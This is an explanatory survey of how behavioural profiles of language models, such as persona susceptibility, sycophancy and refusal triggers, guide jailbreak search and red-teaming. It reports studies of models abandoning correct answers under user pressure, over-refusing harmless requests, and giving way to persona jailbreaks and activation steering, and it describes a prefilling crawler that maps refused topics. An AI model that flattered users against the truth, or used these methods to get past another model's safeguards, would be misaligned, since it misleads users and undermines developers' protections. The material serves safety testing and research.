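# Behavioural profiles of language models as a guide for adversarial search

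## What is a behavioural profile, and how does it steer an attack?

A behavioural profile of a language model is a short description of how the model tends to respond, estimated from its answers to a series of inputs. It describes the model's dispositions, which are ways of responding that recur across many similar inputs. One disposition is persona susceptibility, which is how readily a model takes on an assigned character and how far its safety behaviour changes when it does. Another is sycophancy, which is giving way to a user's view or wishes at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Models also differ in their refusal triggers, which are the topics, phrases or framings that make them refuse whether or not the request is harmful. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

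Attackers and safety testers use behavioural profiles to choose what to try on a model. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and each attempt takes time and money, so a profile that narrows the options is useful if it is accurate and can be produced without too much of either.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safety training should have made it refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, with the aim of protecting its owner or the public. The model being attacked or tested is called the target model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often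 using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system.

A judge, which can be a person, another model or a simple rule, decides whether each attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P) that returns 1 if the response R to the prompt P meets the criteria for success, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of J over all attempts. They stress that this rate is only an estimate. Testers care about whether a response is really harmful, and the judge measures that imperfectly.

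*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three language models as judges of whether an attack had succeeded. When they reported a success they were usually right (precision of 0.81 to 0.94), but they caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes (recall of 0.06 to 0.65). A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judge models did no better on average than a coin toss in adversarial tests. Such judges are nonetheless common. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 23 red-teaming resources for *AI Red-Teaming Design* and found that over half of the evaluation tools used AI scorers, with no discussion of their reliability in the documentation.

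How much of the target a tester can see also matters. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with internal access can also read its weights or its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. *Value Probes* (2026), for instance, uses an estimate taken from the target's activations to guide a search through adversarial conversations. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because these attacks need only the interface that ordinary users have.

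### From fixed lists to a loop

Early red teams wrote their test prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) instead used one language model to write the prompts and a classifier to pick out the target model's harmful answers. This made tests easier to write, but researchers still had to run every one. From 2023 on, they tried to learn more from each answer. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for example, used past results to choose the next test. A search that uses earlier responses to choose the next attempt is called adaptive.

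An adaptive search that uses a profile runs in four steps:

1. Send probes. A probe is an input that someone sends to learn about the target, and it may be harmless in itself. Models choose their words partly at random, so a careful searcher repeats and varies each probe.
2. Summarise the responses as a profile, z.
3. Choose the next attempt by a rule that depends on z.
4. Update z with the outcome, then go back to step 3, or to step 1 if the profile has become doubtful.

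Let zₜ be the profile after t attempts. The searcher draws an attempt aₜ from a distribution π(a | zₜ), sees the response rₜ and the judge's verdict vₜ, and computes a new profile zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, rₜ, vₜ). Methods differ in the selection rule π, the update rule U and the form of z.

Suppose a target has three dispositions, A, B and C. The searcher sends ten harmless probes for each, and the target shows A in 2, B in 7 and C in 4, which gives the profile z = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). The searcher also has three families of attempts, each relying on a different disposition, and follows a simple rule of using the family whose disposition has the highest entry. The search starts with B, and eight attempts in a row fail. If the searcher counts each failure as another trial in which B did not show, B's entry drops from 7/10 to 7/18, or about 0.39. That is just below C's 0.4, so the ninth attempt uses C's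 family.

The thirty probes in the example used more queries than the eight attempts. A profile is worth building only if it later saves more queries than it took to build, which is more likely when the searcher has many requests to try on the same target. The update also conflates how strongly the target shows B on harmless inputs with whether B makes any difference when the request is harmful. B may be as strong as the probes suggested and still be of no use to an attacker, so a better profile would treat the two separately.

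For a real system with this shape, consider the one that Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built at Microsoft Research. One model writes a test, the target answers or acts, and a judge scores the result for risk. The researchers sort possible failures into categories, such as jailbreaks, hallucination and excessive refusal, and for each category r they compute

w(r) = (sum of the risk scores of all tests so far in r) ÷ (number of tests so far in r).

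The weakness profile, w, influences which category the next test comes from. A category without any tests gets a zero, so a low entry can mean either that the target is sound there or that the category hasn't been tested. The system therefore begins by testing broadly across categories. The entries show where a target fails, but they don't show which disposition, if any, lies behind the failures.

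The adaptive tests found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts for every target that had a baseline for comparison. This is decent evidence that adapting the tests helps, but weaker evidence that profiles do, because the system also rewrites its tests for new settings and forces them to vary. Zhang and colleagues point out that the results don't estimate how often the target fails in ordinary use, since the search deliberately focuses on areas where it fails. Different judge models mostly agreed on whether the target had failed a test, but agreed less on how risky the failure was, and the weakness profile averages those risk scores. A poor judge therefore distorts the final tally and also directs the search to the wrong places.

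A profile can consist of sentences instead of numbers, as in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025). A profiling model is given the target's right and wrong answers on an existing benchmark, often with the target's written reasoning. It generates a hypothesis about the pattern behind the errors and writes new questions to test it. The researchers keep the questions that the target gets wrong, group them, and have a model summarise each group in plain language. One finding was that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, associated quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence. The method found hundreds of such descriptions, while earlier methods had found fewer than ten. These descriptions are easy for a person to read and check, but harder than numbers to use in a formula for choosing the next attempt.

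### Fingerprints, capability scores and feedback search

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) defines fingerprinting as identifying the specific model behind a system, down to its version. LLMmap, a well-known method, does this with eight probes. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) uses fingerprinting to catch providers that sell access to one model and serve another, and its procedure gives a binary result for whether the service runs the claimed model. People confuse fingerprints with profiles because both can come from the same data. *AdaptPrint* (2026) notes that a model's behavioural patterns can serve as its fingerprint.

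A fingerprint and an attacker's profile need different features. Pasquini and colleagues, who want to identify the models that drive automated cyberattacks, rate each point of contact with an attacker by its discriminative power, δ. This is the average total variation distance between the inputs that two different attacking systems supply there. It is 0 if all the systems supply the same inputs equally often and 1 if their inputs never overlap. A quirk of wording could score close to 1 and have no bearing on safety. A weakness common to every model would score 0, making it useless in a fingerprint, but it belongs at the top of an attacker's profile. Brown and colleagues found evidence of shared weaknesses, as questions written to defeat a strong model generally defeated weaker ones too. Fingerprinting can still help with profiling, since someone who has identified a model may be able to look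 up an existing profile of it.

A capability score measures what a model can do, such as the share of programming problems it solves, while a disposition is what the model does when it has a choice. Two models with the same mark in a chemistry exam might differ greatly in how easily they give way to a pushy user. In practice, capability and disposition are hard to separate. The profiles by Brown and colleagues include plain errors of legal reasoning alongside failures of safety behaviour, and an error that recurs under certain conditions is hard to classify as purely one or the other.

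The most similar method is plain feedback search. In two well-known versions, PAIR and TAP, an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply from the target. These methods adapt, but Zhang and colleagues observe that they concentrate on improving one attack. With a profile, what the searcher learned from one request also changes which attempt it chooses for the next. This might help considerably. On 50 harmful requests put to Claude Sonnet 3.5, Brown and colleagues report an attack success rate of 32% with a profile, against 12% for PAIR. However, the difference is only ten successes, and it cannot all be attributed to the profile, because their attacking model could also see examples of attacks that had worked before. The distinction between the two approaches is one of degree, since an attacking model with a long transcript may form some general idea of its target without writing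 it down.

### Who builds profiles

An outside attacker usually has black-box access and needs only one success. Mindgard's *Modern AI Red Teaming* (2026), a summary of a talk by the security researcher Aaron Portnoy, makes the point that an attacker who gets a dangerous action one time in a hundred will keep trying. A profile could reduce the number of attempts needed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.01, the attacker needs 299 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a profile raises the probability to 0.03, the attacker needs only 99. The attacker has little reason to care whether the profile is complete, or right about anything except the one weakness that worked.

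Red teams look for many different failures, and they have to record how they found each one so that somebody can fix it. The owner may give them the system prompt (the standing instructions for how a model should behave in a particular product), so they don't have to guess it. Auditors check claims about a model from outside, often with no more access than a paying customer. To compare several models, they must use the same probes on each, which limits how far they can investigate the oddities of any one model.

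Developers have the most options because they can read activations, compare versions and retrain the model when they dislike what a profile shows. Some people build profiles with no attack in mind. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study that adapted human psychological tests to measure the "synthetic personality" of 18 models. The result is still a behavioural profile, and anyone can try to use it to guide an adversarial search.

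### Profiling in commercial testing tools

Several companies now sell profiling as a routine step before a test. One of them, Promptfoo, makes an open-source red-teaming tool. OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, says over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust the tool. Promptfoo's *Target Discovery* describes an agent that questions the target until it has enough information, then writes a profile so that later attacks fit the system. The profile covers the system's purpose, its limitations, the tools it can use, and who the system takes its users to be.

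The security company Palo Alto Networks added a similar feature to its product in February 2026. The company's *Advanced Target Profiling for Context-Aware AI Red Teaming* lists the contents of a profile: industry, use case, competitors, base model, rate limits, guardrails (filters around the model that block unwanted inputs or outputs) and system prompt. The customer supplies some of this information, and an agent collects some by questioning the target. A second agent uses the findings to write attacks. An example profile in cdot65's *redteam targets*, a guide to running the product from the command line, has fields for supported languages, banned keywords and audience type. Banned keywords are fairly close to refusal triggers, but the other fields shown describe the application, and most could be filled in without knowing how the model reacts to pressure. That is probably what customers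 want, since a bank with a chatbot needs to know whether it will leak account data, and a general description of the model's character would not answer that.

Mindgard, a company that sells security tests for AI systems, is a partial exception. Its post *The Missing First Step in AI Security Testing* (2026) advertises a "psycho-analytical risk profile" among the results of its reconnaissance step, alongside the usual system prompts and tool lists. The post promises testing that is "orders of magnitude" faster and cheaper but gives no measurements to support this. In the summary of Portnoy's talk, Mindgard goes further by proposing systematic tests of traits such as helpfulness bias and policy adherence, which are dispositions in the full sense. Neither post explains how to measure these traits, and Mindgard's product documentation page *Reconnaissance Tools* lists only one available tool,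 which checks for guardrails.

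## How are persona susceptibility and sycophancy measured?

Vendors say little about how they measure dispositions, but researchers have published detailed methods for persona susceptibility and sycophancy. To measure persona susceptibility, they assign a model a character and check whether it adopts the character and whether it then answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. To measure sycophancy, they usually ask a model a question, disagree with its answer, and count how often it changes its answer to agree. The results depend heavily on the details of the test.

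### The Assistant Axis

Chat models have a default character, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (The figures ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters.)

They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. With 240 questions and five versions of the instructions, that made 1,200 responses per role. A judge model marked how fully each response expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that did. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They made another vector from the model's responses as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

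v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

The projection of a response's activations onto v measures how close the model is to its default character at that moment. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, while ghost and bard lie far from it. When Lu and colleagues analysed the role vectors without the default responses, the direction in which the roles varied most was close to v in all three models, so the axis isn't just a product of the subtraction.

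Lu and colleagues test role susceptibility with 50 roles from near the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, which models normally play while still identifying themselves as an AI. Each role comes with four sets of instructions and five questions about who the model is, for 1,000 combinations. A judge model classifies each answer as coming from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice. Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the vector v to their activations as they wrote, and measured how the share of answers that didn't come from the assistant changed.

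Steering away from the assistant end raised the share in all three models, but the characters differed. Llama was the most likely to lose the assistant's identity, and its new characters were split about evenly between human and nonhuman. Gemma rarely claimed to be human. Qwen claimed to be human more often than the others, and made up birthplaces and years of work experience. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to theatrical, mystical prose.

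A tester with black-box access can only run this test without steering. The unsteered test probably distinguishes poorly between models, because Lu and colleagues picked roles in which unsteered models usually keep the assistant's identity. Scores also vary widely with the role and how it is assigned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity of 15 historical figures 100% of the time when a system prompt assigned it, but 50.4% of the time when the researchers supplied 32 facts about the person instead. With the second method, the rate was 80% to 100% for famous figures and 0% for obscure ones. A persona susceptibility score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of roles and the method of assigning them.

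Role-play affects safety only if it changes what the model will help with. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 prompts from an existing set of persona jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the questions without the personas. Steering the models towards the assistant end lowered the rate, and they usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

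The researchers also tested whether distance from the default character predicts harmful answers. The model answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

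A correlation can't show that distance causes the harm, but an intervention called activation capping comes closer. It replaces the activations h at a layer by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is a threshold. If the projection is at or above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Leaving the default character therefore seems to explain much of why these jailbreaks work on the two models, though not all of it.

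### Prompted and steered personas

Most safety tests of personas assign them by prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared this with inducing the same personas through the activations. They wrote 25 personas from combinations of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. They assigned each persona in three ways: with a short system prompt, with the same prompt plus five harmless example dialogues, and by steering along a direction for each trait. They then put about 380 harmful requests to the models and had a classifier judge the responses. The average attack success rates were:

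| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama would rank as the safest of the four models in tests that used only system prompts, but last by a wide margin in tests that used only steering.

The safety ranking of the personas changed too. On Llama, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when assigned by prompt. Under steering it was the most dangerous, with an attack success rate of 81.8%, ahead of a persona that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

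To test whether steering's results differed only because it is a stronger intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted it until the persona came through as strongly on harmless questions as it did with the prompt. The rates for the rule-follower were then 3.8% with prompting and still 81.8% with steering. They also tried much weaker steering, which produced fewer harmful answers overall than prompting did. The order of the personas was still nearly the reverse of the order under prompting (a rank correlation of −0.9). However, the reported p-value, 0.037, is what that correlation would give with only five personas.

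Li and colleagues explain this using directions in the model's activations. Researchers have found directions that govern whether a model refuses. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points away from refusal, so steering towards conscientiousness weakens refusal, whatever the word means to a reader. Li and colleagues call this account partial, and it works less well for combinations of traits and for other models. Results for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B hardly differed between steered personas, although the rule-follower's reversal also appeared in a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

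Steering requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker with only a chat window can't use it. Steering is a realistic concern for open-weight models and for companies that use it to customise a model's personality and then test the model only with prompts.

For black-box search, the prompt results may be more useful. The personas that were most dangerous when set by prompt on one model were generally the most dangerous on the others, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. If that holds widely, a searcher can choose a persona without profiling the target first. But *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) combined five personas with three jailbreak attacks on seven models and found that the same persona often made an attack more successful on one model and less successful on another. The results may differ because Li and colleagues tested personas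 without jailbreak attacks. In a separate test of 15 role prompts that users had shared, the attack success rate was 14% with no role, and adding a role changed it by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

### Personas in long conversations

These tests use one or two turns, but people talk to a persona for much longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of over 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at several points and inserted test questions after each cut. This let them test safety at each length without generating a new dialogue for every question. Some questions were unsafe, and others were safe but resembled unsafe ones.

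At the start, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions than models without one, and also refused more safe ones. As the dialogue went on, they refused more unsafe questions, until their refusal rate was close to that of models without a persona. The personas faded at the same time, and by the last round the number of word patterns that distinguished their answers had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept to their personas better, but their personas also faded.

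Over-refusal, by contrast, rose in interview-style dialogues about the character but not in dialogues where the user asked for help with ordinary tasks. A profile built from first messages would therefore overstate how much a persona weakens refusals later in a dialogue, and might understate over-refusal.

Lu and colleagues observed drift in the opposite direction when models with no assigned persona talked to simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness, even though the users weren't attempting a jailbreak. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but not how far the model moved from its previous response (R² of 0.10). So the position seems to depend mostly on what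 the user has just written, and a long dialogue about ordinary tasks would pull a persona back towards the default.

Attack success can depend on information about the user as well as on the character the model plays. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave chat systems harmless memories of a user's life. This raised attack success rates by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the same models without memories. The largest increase, for DeepSeek-V3.2, was from 9% to 31%.

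### Flip rates

The basic measure of sycophancy is the flip rate. The model answers a question, the user objects without giving any evidence, and the model answers again. Counting only questions that the model first answered correctly,

flip rate = (correct first answers that the model then changed) ÷ (correct first answers).

The flip rate can be badly misleading if it isn't restricted to correct first answers, and this restriction is easy to leave out. Suppose two models answer 100 questions each, and each changes 30% of its answers when the user objects. Model A first got 90 right and changed 27 of those, plus 3 of its 10 wrong answers. Model B first got 40 right and changed 4 of those, plus 26 of its 60 wrong answers. With the restriction, A's flip rate is 27/90, or 30%, and B's is 4/40, or 10%. Most of B's changes replaced wrong guesses, and reconsidering those was reasonable because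 the user was right to object.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) found this pattern in real models. The study asked three models questions in six languages and then applied four kinds of pressure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of trials, and in nearly two thirds of those its first answer had been wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer in 52% of trials on a general-knowledge test, and in more than half of those its first answer had been right.

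The flip rate also varied with language. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's was 64% in English and 10% in Japanese, even though it initially answered more questions correctly in English. Llama's was highest in Russian, at 53%, while GPT-5.4 mini's stayed between 16% and 26% in every language. The samples are small (Qwen's English figure comes from 70 questions, each tried with all four kinds of pressure), so gaps of a few points mean little. But Qwen's 54-point gap is large enough that testing it only in English would give a poor idea of how it behaves in Japanese.

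### Influence and firmness

Restricting the count to correct answers still leaves a problem, because a model may know one answer barely and another very well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They use multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly. The lead of the model's own answer â over the option x that the user suggests is

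gap = log p(â) − log p(x),

and the push is the gap before the suggestion minus the gap after it. The model can flip to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the user's 0.3 has a gap of log 2, or about 0.7. A model that gives them 0.98 and 0.01 has a gap of about 4.6. If the user's pressure shifts both gaps by 2 towards the user's answer, the first model switches and the second does not, although the user has influenced both equally. A low flip rate may therefore mean only that a model is confident. Confident models are also harder to correct when they are wrong.

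Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five lineages. Each lineage began with a base model, trained only to predict text, and continued through post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. They found two behaviours that seem to have different origins.

One form of sycophancy is deference to a claim that appears in the prompt along with the question. Base models already showed it, and they gave more weight to some sources and wordings than others. Post-training left these preferences almost unchanged. In ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated across lineages and datasets, base models and the released models trained from them favoured the same kind in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training made the gaps 2 to 20 times larger, so the released models changed their answers less often, even though the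 claims influenced them no less.

The other is capitulation, or dropping an answer already given when the user objects. When the objection gave no reason or alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Most released models gave up over half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user's reply named an alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim appeared in the first prompt. In several models, how firmly the original answer was held made hardly any difference to whether they switched. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model responding to evidence would give up a firmly held answer less readily than a guess.

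This is a careful design, but it mainly covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters choosing between lettered options. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger study, traces capitulation to an earlier stage of training. It measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, mostly on moral questions. In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training, which then raised or lowered capitulation by a median of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers added instruction-style data in the middle of pretraining.

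The two studies define capitulation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the model had given itself. Huang and Cai wrote the first answer for the model, then measured how often it dropped that answer under pressure and subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark. They needed this control to avoid counting instability as sycophancy, because at one early stage OLMo-3 7B dropped 46% of the answers without pressure.

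Huang and Cai also found, more importantly for building a profile, that models with similar average scores gave way on different questions, even when they came from the same base model. An average is therefore a poor guide to which questions will make a particular model give way. Huang and Cai tried to pick out the questions on which Tülu-3 70B gave way most. They got 90% of their picks right using its previous training stage, but only 50% using a sibling model from the same base.

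### Pressure over many turns

Most flip-rate tests stop after one objection. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and adapts each message to the target's last reply. The user holds a false belief about the world in one scenario and a stereotype about a group of people in the other, and each scenario has 100 opening questions. The target "collapses" only when it asserts the false belief or stereotype in its own voice, without conditions, so the test misses milder concessions.

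The collapse rates that Tang and colleagues report include questions on which the target never stated the correct position about the false belief to begin with. They list these questions separately, and the "adjusted" rates in the table exclude them.

| Target | No correct position at first | Collapse by turn 5 | Adjusted | Collapse by turn 25 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 48% | 97% | 97% |
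| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 46% | 92% | 91% |
| Olmo3-7b-Instruct | 37% | 57% | 32% | 90% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 40% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 23% | 65% | 64% |

At turn 5, the small Olmo model has the highest collapse rate of the five. After the adjustment it has the second lowest, because most of its apparent collapses were questions it had got wrong from the start. For the commercial models the adjustment makes little difference. (By turn 25 Olmo is harder to compare with the others, because it could only see the last ten turns.)

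The length of the conversation matters much more. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate rose from 25% at turn 5 to 65% at turn 25, so a test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed more than half of its failures. Models resisted the stereotypes better. Their collapse rates at turn 25 were 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 21% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training penalises stereotypes, while no similar training teaches a model to stick to a fact.

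They also read the reasoning that four of the models wrote before replying. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and scenario, the model's reasoning still contained the correct position when it conceded in its reply, so ignorance can't explain those cases.

The scores also depend on the opponent. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fixed script produced a collapse rate of 20% by turn 5, compared with 50% for the adaptive opponent. With a weaker model as the opponent, the rate at turn 25 fell from 92% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 5 played both the user and the judge and was also one of the targets, so its own result deserves some caution. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

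### One disposition or several?

A profile with a single entry for sycophancy assumes that the same model will be sycophantic in many situations. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested this with eight models and 17,276 conversations and found that the kind of task explained far more of the variation in sycophancy than the model family did. All eight models almost always stuck to well-established facts. On puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer more often when it took more steps to refute.

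Changing the task can shift every model's score while leaving the order of the models roughly intact. In SPINE, the switch from false beliefs to stereotypes lowered every model's collapse rate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest rate, or tied for it, and GPT-5.6 Terra still had the lowest among the chat models. The effect of the type of pressure is less clear. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found it negligible, whereas in Pokharel and Agrawal's study one type was more than twice as effective as any other against GPT-5.4 mini.

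Researchers also use "sycophancy" for behaviours that don't involve abandoning a correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions involved deception or harm. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that steering could change how often a model agreed with false claims without affecting its praise of users. A profile should therefore record praise and agreement separately.

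System prompts can also change the scores. *FIGS* (2026) tested recent models in multi-turn conversations and counted severe failures in about 390 samples per model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 and GPT-6-Astra had 12. With a system prompt that emphasised facts, no model had more than eight. A profile of the bare model may therefore be wrong for a product that uses the model with a different prompt.

Sycophancy also overlaps with persona susceptibility. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a finding by Shah and colleagues that the agreeableness of an assigned persona correlates with sycophancy at up to 0.87. A model that readily adopts personas could therefore be much more sycophantic in some than in others.

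### Do these dispositions predict jailbreaks?

An attacker or tester wants to know whether models that score high on either disposition are also easier to jailbreak. For sycophancy, this link is mostly assumed. There seems to be no published study that measures both sycophancy and jailbreak success in the same set of models and reports the correlation.

The closest correlation across models is between yielding to social pressure from a single user and yielding to it from a group. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models and found an R² of 0.31 (p = 0.03), which is a correlation of about 0.56. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.83. The result supports the idea of a general tendency to yield, but it doesn't involve harmful requests.

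Larger studies of safety benchmarks give little reason to expect that one trait will predict another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and needed three separate factors to describe the results. The factor that included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was almost uncorrelated with the strictness of refusals (0.01). None of the eight benchmarks measures sycophancy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks for AI agents and concluded that this was too low to infer a general safety factor.

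*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) changed sycophancy inside the models to test whether it affects refusal. Lowering it didn't consistently improve their refusal of harmful requests, and raising it hardly changed their refusals. This is fairly strong evidence against a simple link when the request is direct. The paper treats requests with added pressure as a separate case, because pleasing the user is then part of the request and a link is more plausible. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies one kind of training to both problems, but a shared remedy doesn't show that both problems occur in the same models.

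There is good evidence that, within a model, personas are linked to harmful answers. Assigning a character can greatly raise the rate of harmful answers, and capping the activations reverses much of the increase. But Lu and colleagues found their correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 by comparing roles, so these don't show whether more susceptible models are easier to jailbreak. They studied only three models, which is too few to test that.

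Testing it would take more models than most of these studies used. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models that share a developer or a base model would count for less, because they aren't independent. Until someone runs a study of that size, a tester who finds that a target is sycophantic still has to check whether it also complies with harmful requests.

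## How can a model's refusal triggers be mapped?

A refusal map is the part of a behavioural profile that records what makes the target refuse. The simplest map lists topics and the share of requests on each that the target refuses. A fuller map also records the phrasings that change this share, the reasons given for refusing, and the style of the refusal, such as whether it includes an apology or an alternative.

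Models differ so much that each needs its own map. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the company's service rather than the models' weights. A map made from outside therefore describes both the model and any filters around it.

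### The forbidden-topics crawler

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that looks for refused topics without a list to start from. It works like a web crawler, which follows the links on each page to find more pages. It relies on prefilling, a feature of some interfaces that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. The crawler repeats four steps:

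1. Pick a term at random from those found so far. The first is just a generic phrase for a sensitive topic.
2. Use a prefilled opening to make the target list related topics that it avoids, and keep the first ten.
3. Discard duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
4. Have the target write six requests for help with each new term, then try to answer them. If it refuses in at least half of the cases, add the term to the collection.

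At the end, a model groups the terms into topics, and the target ranks them by comparing pairs and choosing the more sensitive one.

Step 4 is needed because a model that has to continue a list may name topics it would discuss without refusing. In an early version, the researchers inserted each term into a fixed question. This caught topics like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as refusals of requests that leave out necessary information.

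The crawler was tested on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them, a recall of 0.83 (the paper's abstract gives 31 topics). Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28, a recall of 0.77, and took fewer prompts to reach that number.

The crawler found every topic that asking found, and only two more. If each method were equally likely to find a topic that the other missed, the crawler would be the one to find both topics a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that it is better. Both methods also found all 16 of the topics that matter most for safety, those that involve harm, such as privacy violations and hate speech. The two topics that asking missed were among the other 20, which include requests for the model's personal experiences and requests beyond its abilities.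 For a model like Tulu-3, asking therefore seems to be enough to list the broad harmful topics, but it doesn't show where within a topic the refusals begin.

Asking worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it missed the model's political refusals. The crawler found many of these, on subjects including Taiwan and the Chinese political system. This is the better argument for the crawler, although its results don't show whether developers intended a refusal or the model generalised from other training. The crawler also needs prefilling, which most popular interfaces don't offer, as Rager and colleagues note.

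### Can models predict their own refusals?

Asking a model about its refusals works only if the model can predict them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Most of Llama's errors were predictions of refusals that didn't happen.

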